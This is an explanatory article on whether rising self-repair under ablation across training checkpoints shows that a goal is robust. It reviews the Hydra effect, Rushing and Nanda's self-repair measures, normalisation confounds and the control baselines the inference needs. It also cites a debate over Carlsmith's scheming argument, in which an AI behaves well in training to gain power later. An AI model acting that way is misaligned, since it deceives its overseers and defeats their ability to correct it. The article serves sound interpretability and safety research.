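# Control baselines for reading rising compensation across training checkpoints as goal robustness

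## What rising compensation is supposed to show, and how it is measured

A trained neural network is a stack of layers, each of which adds something to a running result and passes it on. When researchers switch off one part of the network mid-computation, later parts often change what they add and partly make up for the missing contribution. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, call this self-repair or compensation. It happens within a single forward pass (one run from input to output), without changing the network's weights.

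Suppose researchers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way. At each checkpoint, they remove components that serve the goal and measure how much of the resulting loss the later components make up. The inference under test is that if this share rises across checkpoints, the goal is becoming robust, meaning the network would keep pursuing it even if some of the parts that serve it were damaged. The same argument can be made across model sizes.

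Rising compensation across checkpoints is weaker evidence of goal robustness than it looks. The Hydra experiment found that language models that never received a reward also compensate, so the rise may have nothing to do with the goal. The measure can also drift as a network becomes more confident, and restoring an output score may not be the same as continuing to pursue a goal. No published study seems to have checked all of this on one set of checkpoints, so the inference currently relies on separate experiments that each test part of it.

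### Goals as inner facts, goals as summaries

A disagreement about whether a network can hold a goal at all underlies the inference. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) named the two positions goal realism and goal reductionism. Goal realism is the view that a system can have a goal as an internal fact that explains its behaviour. In the simplest version, a "goal slot" sits beside a general-purpose engine for achieving goals, and changing the slot's content changes what the engine works towards. Goal reductionism is the view that training produces a collection of heuristics that different situations activate, and that the system's "goal" is a summary of the resulting behaviour rather than an internal cause of it.

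Belrose and Pope were responding to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so as to gain power later, set out an argument that training might favour schemers because so many different goals would motivate scheming. Belrose and Pope reject all such counting arguments. Their passage on realism is the part of the essay that matters for compensation, although the main case does not depend on it. Belrose later described it as "an argument in the alternative", meant to block readers who still wanted to count goals after giving up on counting behaviours.

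One of their arguments is that a network with a separate goal slot has to carry information that would be useful for some possible goal but is useless for the present one, while training generally gets better results by specialising the whole network for its task. Another is a thought experiment about a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate N possible plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The system has an explicit inner objective, but raising N produces plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room endlessly and never operate, rather than a system that skilfully avoids lawsuits. One can extend the example to damage. If engineers disabled the classifier and a backup classifier took over, the inner objective would have survived, but "avoids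 lawsuits" would describe the system's behaviour no better than before.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that in a world where small black dots are usually flies, a frog does equally well whether it aims at flies or at dots. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, while Belrose and Pope take it as a sign that goals have no precise content to begin with. A commenter on their essay cites a machine-learning counterpart from Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand edge learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. The same ambiguity affects compensation. A component that pushes the agent to the right serves "get the coin" and "go right" equally well on the training levels. If later components make up for its loss, they restore movement to the right, and the repair curve would have the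 same shape under either description of the goal.

In the EA Forum thread on the essay, Carlsmith objected that explicit goals plainly do help explain human behaviour. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to be there and has a representation of how the flight gets him there. He granted that if models are goal-directed only in a deflationary sense, scheming becomes "a way weirder hypothesis", but he thought a model that reasons about explicit goals as strategic humans do would meet a more demanding standard. Matthew Barnett said one needs no strong form of realism to expect AIs that robustly pursue goals, and Belrose answered that she and Pope had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. David Mathers argued that the essay conflates two claims, because a representation can be physically real in a network without there being a precise fact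 about what it represents. He also asked whether interpretability research gives any evidence for realism about goals.

Compensation could matter to that last question. Belrose and Pope complain that goal realism leads only to "unfalsifiable speculation". A realist could reply that the damage experiment tests a prediction that can fail. If a goal is an inner fact that the rest of the network serves, then destroying one means to the goal should leave the goal in place, and the network should switch to other means. This should be clearest in networks that have acquired the goal most firmly.

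Reductionists have a practical reason to care as well, since behaviour that survives damage is harder to remove, whatever one thinks about inner facts. They also have a theoretical reason. Belrose and Pope hold that goals supervene on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal cannot change without some change in what it would do in some possible scenario. Suppose two networks act alike on every input and differ only in how well they compensate for lost parts. Whether they have the same goal depends on whether surgery on the network counts as a scenario. If it does, compensation is one more behavioural disposition, and the reductionist can accommodate any result. If it does not, the networks differ only in mechanism. Belrose and Pope do not settle this, but they concede that someone who wants to reduce everything to physics might reduce goals directly to brain states. Such a reductionist could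 treat compensation as part of having a goal.

### Goals that regrow

Ben Goertzel, who designs an architecture for AI agents called Hyperon, states the positive view unusually explicitly in *Goals That Grow Back* (July 2026). He imagines a system that appears to value honesty and asks what happens when the sentence stating that value is erased. He distinguishes three grades of having a goal. A system stores a goal if a statement of the goal exists inside it. The goal is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself do not drift away from it. The system possesses the goal if its ordinary operation regenerates a working equivalent after damage, including the goal's control over behaviour and not just the words.

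Goertzel describes the criterion's measurement as a dial that reads zero when the goal is fully in control and rises as the goal's supports fail. For a system to possess the goal, its normal thinking and memory upkeep must keep turning the dial down. Damage may turn the dial up only in proportion to the amount of damage, so that a small injury never sends the system far off. Mathematically, the dial is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles towards a resting state, and the natural choice for it is the expected time to recovery.

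To measure compensation, one copies the agent into a sandbox, damages the copy in controlled ways, and plots recovery time against the amount of damage. The damage can involve deleting the goal's statement, erasing the memories that support it, or cutting its links to action. The plot gives what Goertzel calls regenerative depth, the amount and kinds of damage a value can absorb and still return. He proposes leaving some kinds of damage out of the original fit and checking whether regenerative depth predicts recovery from those too. This is a good feature because it makes the claim falsifiable. He also proposes a check on content, under which a system never held one definite value if two repair routes regrow different values from the same damage.

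All of this is still a proposal. Goertzel says the experiments have not yet been run, and testing a single agent with one instrumented value would produce the first recorded measurement of regenerative depth.

The proposal is also specific to agents with an explicit long-term memory, such as Goertzel's OmegaClaw systems. In these agents, each core value has its own region of a knowledge graph, with memories from which it could regrow, plus explicit repair rules that rebuild a missing statement or reconnect it to decisions. Because the designers put the repair in, regrowth would confirm that the design works but would be little evidence of whether training alone produces anything similar. Goertzel expects that in most present-day AI systems nothing would happen after the deletion. A language model follows the goal in its prompt and would follow the opposite one just as readily. He thinks reinforcement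 learning is "not obviously better off", because one can swap the reward function without changing the architecture.

Goertzel's biological examples both involve slow reorganisation. A kitten regains sight after losing much of its visual cortex, and a woman recovers most functions over a couple of years after a severe brain injury. A network with frozen weights does not reorganise like this between forward passes. Applying the criterion to checkpoints therefore requires replacing recovery time with the share of a lost contribution that returns within one pass. Goertzel does not make this substitution, and his doubts about language models suggest he might not accept it.

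### Taking a part out and measuring the difference

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the definitions needed for most of this subject. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, roughly word fragments, and at each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The model's components are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Every component adds a vector to a shared running total, the residual stream. The final stream r is the sum of the component outputs, r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ. A normalisation step called LayerNorm rescales r, and a final matrix turns the result into logits.

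If one treats the normalisation as linear for a given input, the logit of the correct next token also splits into a sum, with one term per component. The term for a component is its direct effect (DE):

DEᵢ = w · Cᵢ

where w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct token's logit. The direct effect is what the component adds to the output with everything downstream held fixed. It leaves out whatever the component contributes by feeding later components.

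Ablation means replacing a component's output during the forward pass. Researchers can substitute zero, the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on some unrelated input (resample ablation, which Rushing and Nanda mostly use). The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream is free to respond:

Δlogit = logit after ablation − logit before

If nothing downstream depended on the component, the total effect would equal the change in the component's own direct effect, ΔDE. Usually it does not, and the gap is the measure of compensation:

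self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Rushing and Nanda give an example. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. A resample ablation replaces its output with something unrelated, whose direct effect is near zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. The logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Dividing by the direct effect that the ablation removed gives the repair fraction:

repair fraction = (Δlogit − ΔDE) / (−ΔDE) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

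Later components have restored 60 per cent of what the head used to add. The other rows of the table use invented numbers to show what else the formula can return.

| Case | ΔDE | Δlogit | Self-repair | Repair fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda's example | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| No net response downstream (invented) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcorrection (invented) | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
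| Downstream breakage (invented) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

For an agent that chooses moves in a game, the calculation is the same but uses action scores instead of token scores.

The breakage row matters because a head's output is also an input to later components. Removing the head can disrupt those components while also triggering compensation elsewhere, and Δlogit measures only the sum of these effects, so measured self-repair is a net figure. If later components come to depend less on a head over training, removing it breaks less and measured self-repair rises, even if no component has become better at compensating for it.

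Rushing and Nanda warn that measuring repair as a fraction of the direct effect often gives extreme, uninterpretable values. For example, if the direct effect were 0.01 and the logit happened to rise by 0.02, the repair fraction would be 3. They deal with this partly by looking only at the 2 per cent of tokens on which a head's direct effect is largest. That is sensible for a single model, but across checkpoints the same rule would select a different set of tokens each time, and a change in the tokens could be mistaken for a change in the network.

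Measured compensation also depends on what replaces the ablated output. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Rushing and Nanda compared the scale by which LayerNorm divides the residual stream before and after ablation. On the head's most important tokens, the scale shrank in 90.66 per cent of cases under resample ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and every case under zero ablation. Dividing by a smaller scale makes the logits larger, which the formula counts as repair. Measurements from different checkpoints are therefore not comparable unless they all use the same type of ablation. Zero ablation is a poor choice in any case because it disturbs the scale most.

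### Repair without a repairer

The LayerNorm result has a consequence that goes to the heart of the inference. Write S for the scale before ablation and S′ for the scale after it. When a head in the last layer goes missing, and no later head or MLP layer could react, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the original logit times a small positive number, so it grows with the model's confidence in the correct token, regardless of what the removed head contributed. For example, with invented values of 1.02 for S/S′ and 0.5 for the removed direct effect, a correct-token logit of 10 at an early checkpoint gives Δlogit = 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Self-repair is then 0.19 and the repair fraction is 0.38. If the logit rises to 15 by a later checkpoint and nothing else changes, Δlogit = 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, self-repair is 0.29 and the repair fraction is 0.58.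 Compensation has risen by about half only because the model became more confident in the correct token.

It is hard to determine how much of real self-repair works this way. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the LayerNorm contribution averages around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers, after capping extreme values, but they caution that the figure is only a rough indication.

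Another mechanism involves a downstream unit, here called a counterweight, that already opposes an upstream signal in the intact model. In Rushing and Nanda's illustration, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, reacting to it, subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component leaves the later one with nothing to react to, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than the x that the direct effect predicted. The repair fraction is 0.7 even though no component has taken over the early one's work, because the later one stops subtracting 0.7x.

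Rushing and Nanda write that when they first found self-repair, they assumed models were doing it on purpose. After the LayerNorm finding, they think many instances, though not necessarily all, may be by-products of pushing the network into internal states that no real input would produce. They also call it a strong limitation that they measured the repair of direct effects and not of behaviour. This is a serious gap for goal robustness, because an agent may reach the coin or miss it whether its action scores recover by 60 per cent or hardly at all.

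### Three things called repair

Compensation, as just defined, happens within one forward pass. It is easy to confuse with recovery through further training, where researchers damage a network and then resume training until the lost performance returns. Further training changes the weights, and the natural measure of recovery is the number of training steps it takes. The reward or the training data also supplies the target again, so a network can recover a skill even if it retained no trace of the goal.

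A model can also edit damaged weights deliberately. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an intact 27-billion-parameter model found and rewrote corrupted values in a damaged copy of itself, which brought the copy back to 83 per cent of the original accuracy on image tasks.

Goertzel's regrowth doesn't exactly match any of these. His agents undergo no gradient training, but their memory changes while they recover, which can take many steps of thought. A high repair fraction in one forward pass is therefore not evidence of possession in his sense. A network might also relearn its task quickly even if its repair fraction is zero.

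### What a control is for

A control is a comparison case that shares as much as possible with the case of interest and lacks the one factor that is supposed to explain the result. If the result appears in the control as well, that factor was not needed to produce it. Say the repair fraction for an agent's goal components rises from 0.2 to 0.5 over training (invented numbers). By itself that sounds impressive. If a comparison model without the goal goes from 0.2 to 0.45 over the same period, only 0.05 of the rise is left for the goal to explain, and that may well be noise. The inference from rising compensation to a robust goal needs four such checks, preferably on the same set of checkpoints:

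- The imitation arm is a supervised model of the same architecture and size that learns to copy the agent's behaviour, so any rise it shares with the agent does not depend on learning from reward.
- A random-objective agent learns by the same algorithm from a reward unrelated to the goal under study, and it shows how much compensation this kind of training produces whatever the goal.
- Goal-irrelevant components sit inside the agent itself and match the goal components in size of effect, depth and activity while serving another function, which makes it possible to tell a rise around the goal from a rise everywhere.
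- A correction for capability growth takes out the part of the rise that comes from better task performance and more confident outputs, as in the LayerNorm example, where the logit went from 10 to 15 and nothing else changed.

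## Self-repair in models trained without any reward

All four checks depend on the assumption that compensation can appear in a network that lacks the goal under study. The best evidence that it can comes from language models trained only to predict the next token.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, came across compensation while trying to automate ablation studies at Google DeepMind. They used a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from the company's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, with the end of each statement removed, so the model had to supply, for example, the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. On each prompt they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely.

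They compared the direct effect of each layer with the total effect of ablating it. On most prompts and at most layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also disrupts the layers after it.

To find out which layers were offsetting the damage, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in the intact model, then again after applying a resample ablation to one layer. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers' contributions barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

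In the intact model, the late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the leading token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They lowered it less after an attention layer that had promoted the token was removed.

A toy model in the same paper separates reduced erasure from takeover by a later layer. A component x copies an input u, so x = u in the intact model, and a later component f adds something to the output:

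y = x + f(x, u)

There are two simple ways to make y immune to setting x to zero:

- **Erasure:** f = −x. The output is 0 whether or not x is intact.
- **Takeover:** f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u whether or not x is intact.

Suppose u = 1. In both circuits, setting x to zero removes a direct effect of 1 and leaves the output unchanged, so the repair fraction is 1. In the erasing circuit, however, the signal never reached the output, even before x was set to zero. Only the takeover circuit preserves a working function, which a claim about robust goals would require. Because the repair fraction is the same in both circuits, distinguishing them requires looking at which later components changed and in what direction.

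The real model contains both, and the mix depends on depth. McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer on every prompt and summed the changes in direct effect across all later layers. When they ablated early layers, much of the response came from changes in later attention layers. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less.

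At layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream response across prompts. The response was therefore very predictable, but this figure does not measure how much of the damage was repaired. That depends on the slope of the fitted line, which was below one at every layer past layer 13. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, takeover and reduced erasure together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The most regular compensation in the study happened at layer 23, where hardly anything took over.

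DeepMind's model compensated for a kind of damage that nobody had deliberately exposed it to. It was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step, and without stochastic depth, a related technique that skips whole layers at random. Wang and colleagues (2022), who had earlier found "backup" attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small, had suggested dropout as the cause, since a network trained with missing parts might learn to do without them.

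This result shows that compensation can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still add to compensation in networks that use it. A comparison model for a reward-trained agent should therefore use the same dropout setting as the agent.

### Single heads on ordinary text

The Hydra experiment covers only the ablation of whole layers, in one model and on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that removing smaller components might give cleaner results. They ablated individual attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using text from The Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the Llama models.

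Rushing and Nanda found compensation in the later layers of models of every family and size they tried. It was partial on average, as in Chinchilla, and no more regular. They give "the direct effects of all late layer heads are self-repaired by 70%" as an example of a tidy hypothesis that their data immediately refute. In Pythia-410M, they plotted individual tokens for four hand-picked heads. Two looked repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. Another had large direct effects on many tokens, but these had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Sometimes repair exceeded the original direct effect, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

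In the last MLP layer, Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the compensating. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet when they ablated one late head, the strongest compensating neuron made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Many of the compensating neurons normally counteract the head, and which neurons compensate depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of tokens, even though they looked only at the tokens with the most repair. A large minority of the layer's neurons shifted slightly, some in each direction, and their effects mostly cancelled out.

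This fits poorly with the idea that a network keeps a dedicated spare for each important part. It also makes checkpoints harder to compare, because with this much scatter between tokens, an average over a few hundred prompts could change from one checkpoint to the next through sampling alone.

### How normalisation restores a logit

Some of the repair that Rushing and Nanda measured came from normalisation rather than from any neuron or head. The last-layer formula given earlier shows that a smaller normalisation scale amplifies the existing logits. It does not explain why removing a head should make the scale smaller, which happens for a geometric reason.

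The scale is proportional to the length of the residual stream, considered as a vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything except one head adds up to a vector of length 50, and that the head adds a vector of length 2 pointing partly in the same direction, at an angle of 60 degrees. The length of the whole stream is

√(50² + 2 × 50 × 2 × 0.5 + 2²) = √2604 ≈ 51.03

Now replace the head's output with its output on some unrelated text. The replacement also has length 2 but has no particular reason to line up with the rest, so take it to be at a right angle. The length becomes

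√(50² + 2²) = √2504 ≈ 50.04

The final normalisation now divides by a number about 2 per cent smaller. This matches the ratio of 1.02 in the earlier example, where normalisation added 0.2 to a logit of 10. Rushing and Nanda regard a head's direct effect as significant if it is above about 1, so 0.2 is a noticeable part of what the ablation removed.

Normalisation is likely to compensate most on the tokens where a head matters most, which is where researchers look for the effect. When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components are probably promoting it too. The head's output then lines up well with the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream more and normalisation amplifies the remainder more. The amplification would be the same for a goal component and for a component that closes quotation marks, if their outputs had the same size and direction relative to the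 stream.

To reach their estimate of around 30 per cent, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers from each head's measured repair, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They then divided this remainder by the head's direct effect on each token, capped the result between 0 and 100 per cent, and averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens where the head mattered most.

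The result is a share of the direct effect, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of self-repair. These shares can differ widely. If later components restore 60 per cent of a direct effect and normalisation supplies half of that, normalisation accounts for 30 per cent of the direct effect but 50 per cent of the self-repair. The capping also makes the figure harder to interpret. The paper acknowledges that the figure could partly mean that the normalisation effect is larger than the head's whole direct effect in 30 per cent of cases.

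Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu reported a much lower figure in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). They asked language models whether factual statements were true or false, and disturbed the one or two core neurons that carried more than half of each model's verdict. They then measured how much more a given downstream unit contributed. To check whether normalisation could explain the increase, they audited one prominent unit in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the increase, at the strongest disturbance, and at most 0.6 per cent for disturbances within the range that ordinary inputs produce. In half of the comparisons, normalisation would have pushed the result in the wrong direction. The audited units also went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which normalisation cannot explain because multiplying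 a contribution by a positive number does not change its sign.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move the core neurons towards, or past, their values on the opposite statement |
| Length of the residual stream | Usually shrinks on the tokens that matter most to the head | Shrinks in some cases and grows in others |
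| What normalisation amplifies | The whole logit of the correct token | The contribution of one downstream unit |
| What the percentage is a share of | The ablated head's direct effect | The rise in that unit's contribution |
| Units measured | Heads throughout the later layers | Three units chosen as clear examples |

The intervention probably matters most. Ablation removes a contribution from the stream, which tends to shorten the stream. The true-or-false experiment adds an opposing signal, which lengthens the stream again if it is strong enough. In two of the three models, the stream grew with the disturbance on true statements, so normalisation was shrinking the remaining contributions. Ahmad and colleagues state that their audit does not transfer to deletion and recommend holding the normalisation scale fixed in any experiment that deletes components.

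The 4.5 per cent figure shows that some downstream responses are real changes in what a unit contributes. Rushing and Nanda never denied this, so the figure does not correct their 30 per cent one. The audited models had all been through instruction tuning, so they provide no evidence about the base rate for models trained on text alone. The 30 per cent figure is the relevant warning for checkpoint comparisons that use ordinary ablation, and it is easy to address by repeating the measurement with the normalisation scale frozen at its intact value. If the rise across checkpoints disappears, normalisation was producing it.

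### Damage that later layers do not repair

Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six tabular foundation models, which take in a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without changing their weights. Developers typically train these models on many synthetic tables to predict the correct label, without any reward.

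The main experiments used 49 two-class datasets, such as one for predicting whether a bank's customer will leave. Rezaei Balef and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and checked how well the network could classify at each later depth. They trained a separate decoder for every layer, since the network's own decoder works properly only on the final layer's output. If the score drops right after the skipped layer and recovers further on, later layers have repaired the damage. If it never drops, the skipped layer was redundant. Many robustness tests look only at the final score, which can't distinguish these two cases.

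The score generally recovered when middle or later layers were skipped, most visibly in TabPFN(v2). When the earliest layers were skipped, most of the models never recovered. TabICL and LimiX-2M tolerated the loss of early layers better. Both process the table extensively before it reaches these layers, so their first layers do less work that no other part can replace.

These results are hard to compare with the 70 per cent from Chinchilla because the score here is ROC-AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. A network could regain its ROC-AUC while its logits stayed weaker than before. But ROC-AUC is closer to behaviour than a restored logit is.

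The pattern across depth matters more here, because whether the same network repairs damage can depend on which layer is damaged. A reward-trained agent might show no repair for a goal component in an early layer and a lot for one in a middle layer, with no difference in how firmly it holds the goal.

### Explanations that need no goal

Several explanations of compensation involve only the architecture or training in general. They are compatible with each other, and none is supported well enough to explain everything above.

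One explanation for self-repair starts from the fact that every layer adds to a running total, so a signal can pass through a layer or around it. A network with n layers therefore contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image classifiers of this type and, according to McGrath and colleagues, concluded that such networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones. Most of the paths that matter are short, and layers often do not depend on one another. Removing a layer therefore leaves most of the short paths intact. In a 32-layer network, for example, a path through only three layers has a 29 in 32 chance, or about 91 per cent, of avoiding a randomly removed layer.

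The ensemble view explains well why networks survive damage, but it does not explain compensation as defined here. If the paths were fully independent, removing a component would change the output by exactly that component's direct effect, and the repair fraction would be zero. The network would still perform well because the other paths had been contributing all along. In Chinchilla, attention layer 20 contributed more after layer 18 was removed, which needs a different explanation.

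On the iterative inference view, each layer takes the current state of the residual stream as a draft of the answer and reduces the remaining error. Removing a layer therefore leaves more error for later layers to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ablation opens a gap in some logit and each of five later layers closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap. The final gap is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 of the original, so the repair fraction is 0.67. If further training raised each layer's share to 30 per cent, the repair fraction would rise to 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. This rise would reflect the network becoming better at refining answers on any task.

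Rushing and Nanda call the framework speculative and discuss evidence for and against it. In its favour, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which copy a person's name into the answer when the main name-copying heads are ablated, also copy names on ordinary text when nothing is ablated. They also start copying names when they receive the input that normally goes to the main heads. This suggests that the backups are ordinary heads that have an overlapping function and happen to sit later in the network. Some heads also contribute less when researchers feed the heads' output back into their input, as one would expect if the output also signalled that the task was complete.

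Heads that look up the previous token do not seem to undergo repair, and neither do induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal. Other tasks depend on several heads working in sequence, and a later layer could not easily repeat the whole sequence. Iterative inference may therefore apply to only some of a network's functions.

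In an experiment from the tabular study that bears more directly on the idea, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a small network with six layers, another with a single layer, and a third with a single layer that runs up to six times in a row. The looped network performed almost identically to the six-layer one with about a fifth of the parameters, while the single layer run once did clearly worse. At least at this small scale, depth mostly provides repeated rounds of the same kind of improvement, which explains why later rounds can make up for a missing one. In the full-sized models, however, swapping neighbouring layers generally hurt performance, so their layers are not interchangeable.

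McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that compensation may help during training. They find it puzzling because it protects against damage that never occurs when a language model is in use, so it seems to waste parameters. But if training updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates broken components will do better, and the breakages would act as a "natural dropout". They stress that this is conjecture, and the paper does not test it. If true, it would weaken the inference from compensation to goals. Reinforcement learning often produces noisier updates than supervised learning, so an agent might come to compensate more than its imitation arm for that reason alone.

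### Why a level alone is uninformative

Suppose a reward-trained agent restores 70 per cent of the contribution of a component that serves its goal. Chinchilla's middle layers restored about that much while the model completed trivia questions. This level of restoration supports the hypothesis that the agent has a robust goal only to the extent that it is more likely in networks with such a goal than in networks without one. Nothing so far suggests that it is rare in networks without one, so the agent's 70 per cent is no evidence that its goal is robust.

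The inference from compensation to goal robustness becomes trivial if a defender counts predicting text as a language model's goal. Every trained network has a training objective, so compensation would show only that the network had been trained. It could not distinguish an agent that would keep pursuing the coin after damage from a classifier that predicts which customers will leave a bank.

The 70 per cent from Chinchilla is for whole layers and factual prompts, single heads range from no repair to more than full repair, and the tabular results are in different units. These numbers therefore can't give a universal base rate, or a threshold above which compensation indicates a goal. The base rate has to come from a matched comparison network under the same ablations at the same depths. Only a gap between the two networks, or a rise that the comparison network does not share, could then be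 evidence for a robust goal.

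## Repair that grows during ordinary pretraining

The simplest place to look for a rise in compensation without any reward is pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, measured models that had finished this phase, so their results show how much those models compensate but not how compensation changed during pretraining.

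Only one study seems to have plotted self-repair over training. It found a small rise, measured in units that cannot be converted into a repair fraction. The other evidence is indirect and mostly concerns when the heads that could do the repairing appear.

### Self-repair plotted over training

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) asked whether the Hydra effect comes from the structure of the training data. They made up two languages with the same vocabulary. In one, every sequence has a hidden topic, which influences a hidden subtopic in each of its 16 segments. The last token of a segment depends on both the topic and the subtopic. A model can therefore infer the topic from several separate places in the text. The other language has segments and subtopics but no topic.

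They trained a six-layer network on each language with ten random seeds and ablated each attention head every 200 training steps. Compensation rose during training on the language with topics and stayed near zero on the other. When they ablated whole layers, the difference between the languages was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Rohweder and colleagues then compared three larger models. Two were identical 17-million-parameter models, one trained on an artificial grammar and the other on text in which each token depends only on the few tokens before it. The third was OLMo-1B, an open language model trained on natural text, whose developers published checkpoints. To save computing time, the researchers ablated only whole layers and measured only the next layer's response. The grammar model and OLMo-1B compensated, while the model trained on short-range text did not. Early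 in training, the compensation was in the deeper layers, and by the end it was concentrated in the middle ones.

Because of this shift in depth, following a single component across checkpoints could give a rising curve if the component is in the middle of the network and a falling one if it is near the end, even within the same training run.

The measure itself also limits what one can conclude. For an ablated layer l′ and a later layer l, it is

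score(l′, l) = average of (target logit at layer l after ablation − target logit at layer l before)

and the summary curve for the toy models takes the largest value over all pairs of layers. Rohweder and colleagues do not divide by the direct effect that the ablation removed, so the score can rise simply because the model's logits grow. They also used zero ablation, which disturbs normalisation more than the alternatives do.

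They attribute the rise to several parts of the text carrying separate evidence about the same hidden variable. If the training updates for these sources barely interfere with each other, different components specialise in different sources. All of these components then estimate the same variable, so the network can spare any one of them. In the toy models, interference between heads did fall at about the same training step as compensation rose.

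According to the theorem behind this explanation, removing one of these components leaves the correct token's logit, on average, at least as high as before, but fully trained language models usually repair only part of the loss. The proof also assumes that the component's average contribution is about zero given the rest of the network, so there would be little direct effect to repair.

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchical structure in the data is necessary for the Hydra effect. Their comparison can't fully separate structure from capability, because the models trained on unstructured data also had less to learn. The model trained on short-range text, for example, never learned to use information from earlier in its context. Either way, compensation rose without a reward, and a comparison model for a reward-trained agent should be trained on data with the same structure as the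 agent's.

No one seems to have published the baseline that checkpoint comparisons most need, which is the repair fraction of individual heads in an ordinary language model, measured at many points in pretraining and over several seeds. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, so someone could measure this without training anything.

### Repairs that the experimenter makes

In September 2026, Ravulapalli and Chadha reported a much steeper curve in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, but for a different kind of repair. They gave Pythia models a list of pairs, each linking a name to a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. When a model answered wrongly, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, could sometimes still recover the right answer.

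The intervention uses the probe's answer to correct the model's. At one chosen layer, it adds a vector that points from the model's answer towards the probe's answer and is half as long as the internal state. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the model and the probe already agree, nothing changes. In Pythia-1.4B, this repaired 1.9% of the failures early in pretraining and 66.8% late, rising nearly steadily over seven checkpoints. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the share rose from 15.8% to 51.1%.

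None of this is self-repair, because the researchers removed no component, and they, not later layers, made the correction. A network that compensated strongly for disturbances might even counteract such an intervention.

The control conditions help explain the rise. Ravulapalli and Chadha also pushed the models towards the true answer (the "oracle target") and in a random direction with a vector of the same length. The percentages below are calculated from their counts and differ slightly from the headline figures.

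| Model | Training step | Failures | Repaired with oracle target | Repaired with probe's answer | Repaired with random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
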